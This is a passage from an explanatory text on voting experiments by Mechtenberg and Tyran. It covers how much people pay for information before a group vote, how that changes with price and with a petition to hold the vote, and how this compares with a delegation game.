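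Suppose a member expects the other six to buy hints and follow them. Her vote can decide the result only if the six split evenly, which happens about 28 per cent of the time. A hint makes her 10 percentage points more likely to choose correctly, so it raises the group's chance of success by 2.8 percentage points, which is worth 0.69 euros to her. If she cares only about money, she should buy it for 0.10 euros but not for 0.90. In the delegation game, she would pay up to 2.50 euros for the hint if a correct ballot were worth 25 euros to her.

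Mechtenberg and Tyran found that people bought more information than they would have if they had cared only about money, and report that Bhattacharya, Duffy and Kim found the same in a similar experiment in 2017. But people bought less when the price was higher, so they did not treat informing themselves as a duty at any price. This fits the idea that people place some value on casting an informed vote, as the delegation game assumes, but weigh it against the effort.

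How much information people bought also depended on what they expected of one another. In some sessions, a group voted only if enough members had signed a petition for a vote. In others, the researchers imposed a vote or a decision by the mayor. Members bought more information when their own petition had led to the vote. Mechtenberg and Tyran explain that a successful petition made people more confident that others would inform themselves, and many wanted to do their share in return.

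In the delegation game, the same confidence would have the opposite effect, because a voter could delegate to a colleague whom she expected to study the issue. The members of these groups could not delegate once the vote had begun. Nobody seems to have tested whether they would still be willing to do their share if each could delegate to a colleague who had already bought the hint.
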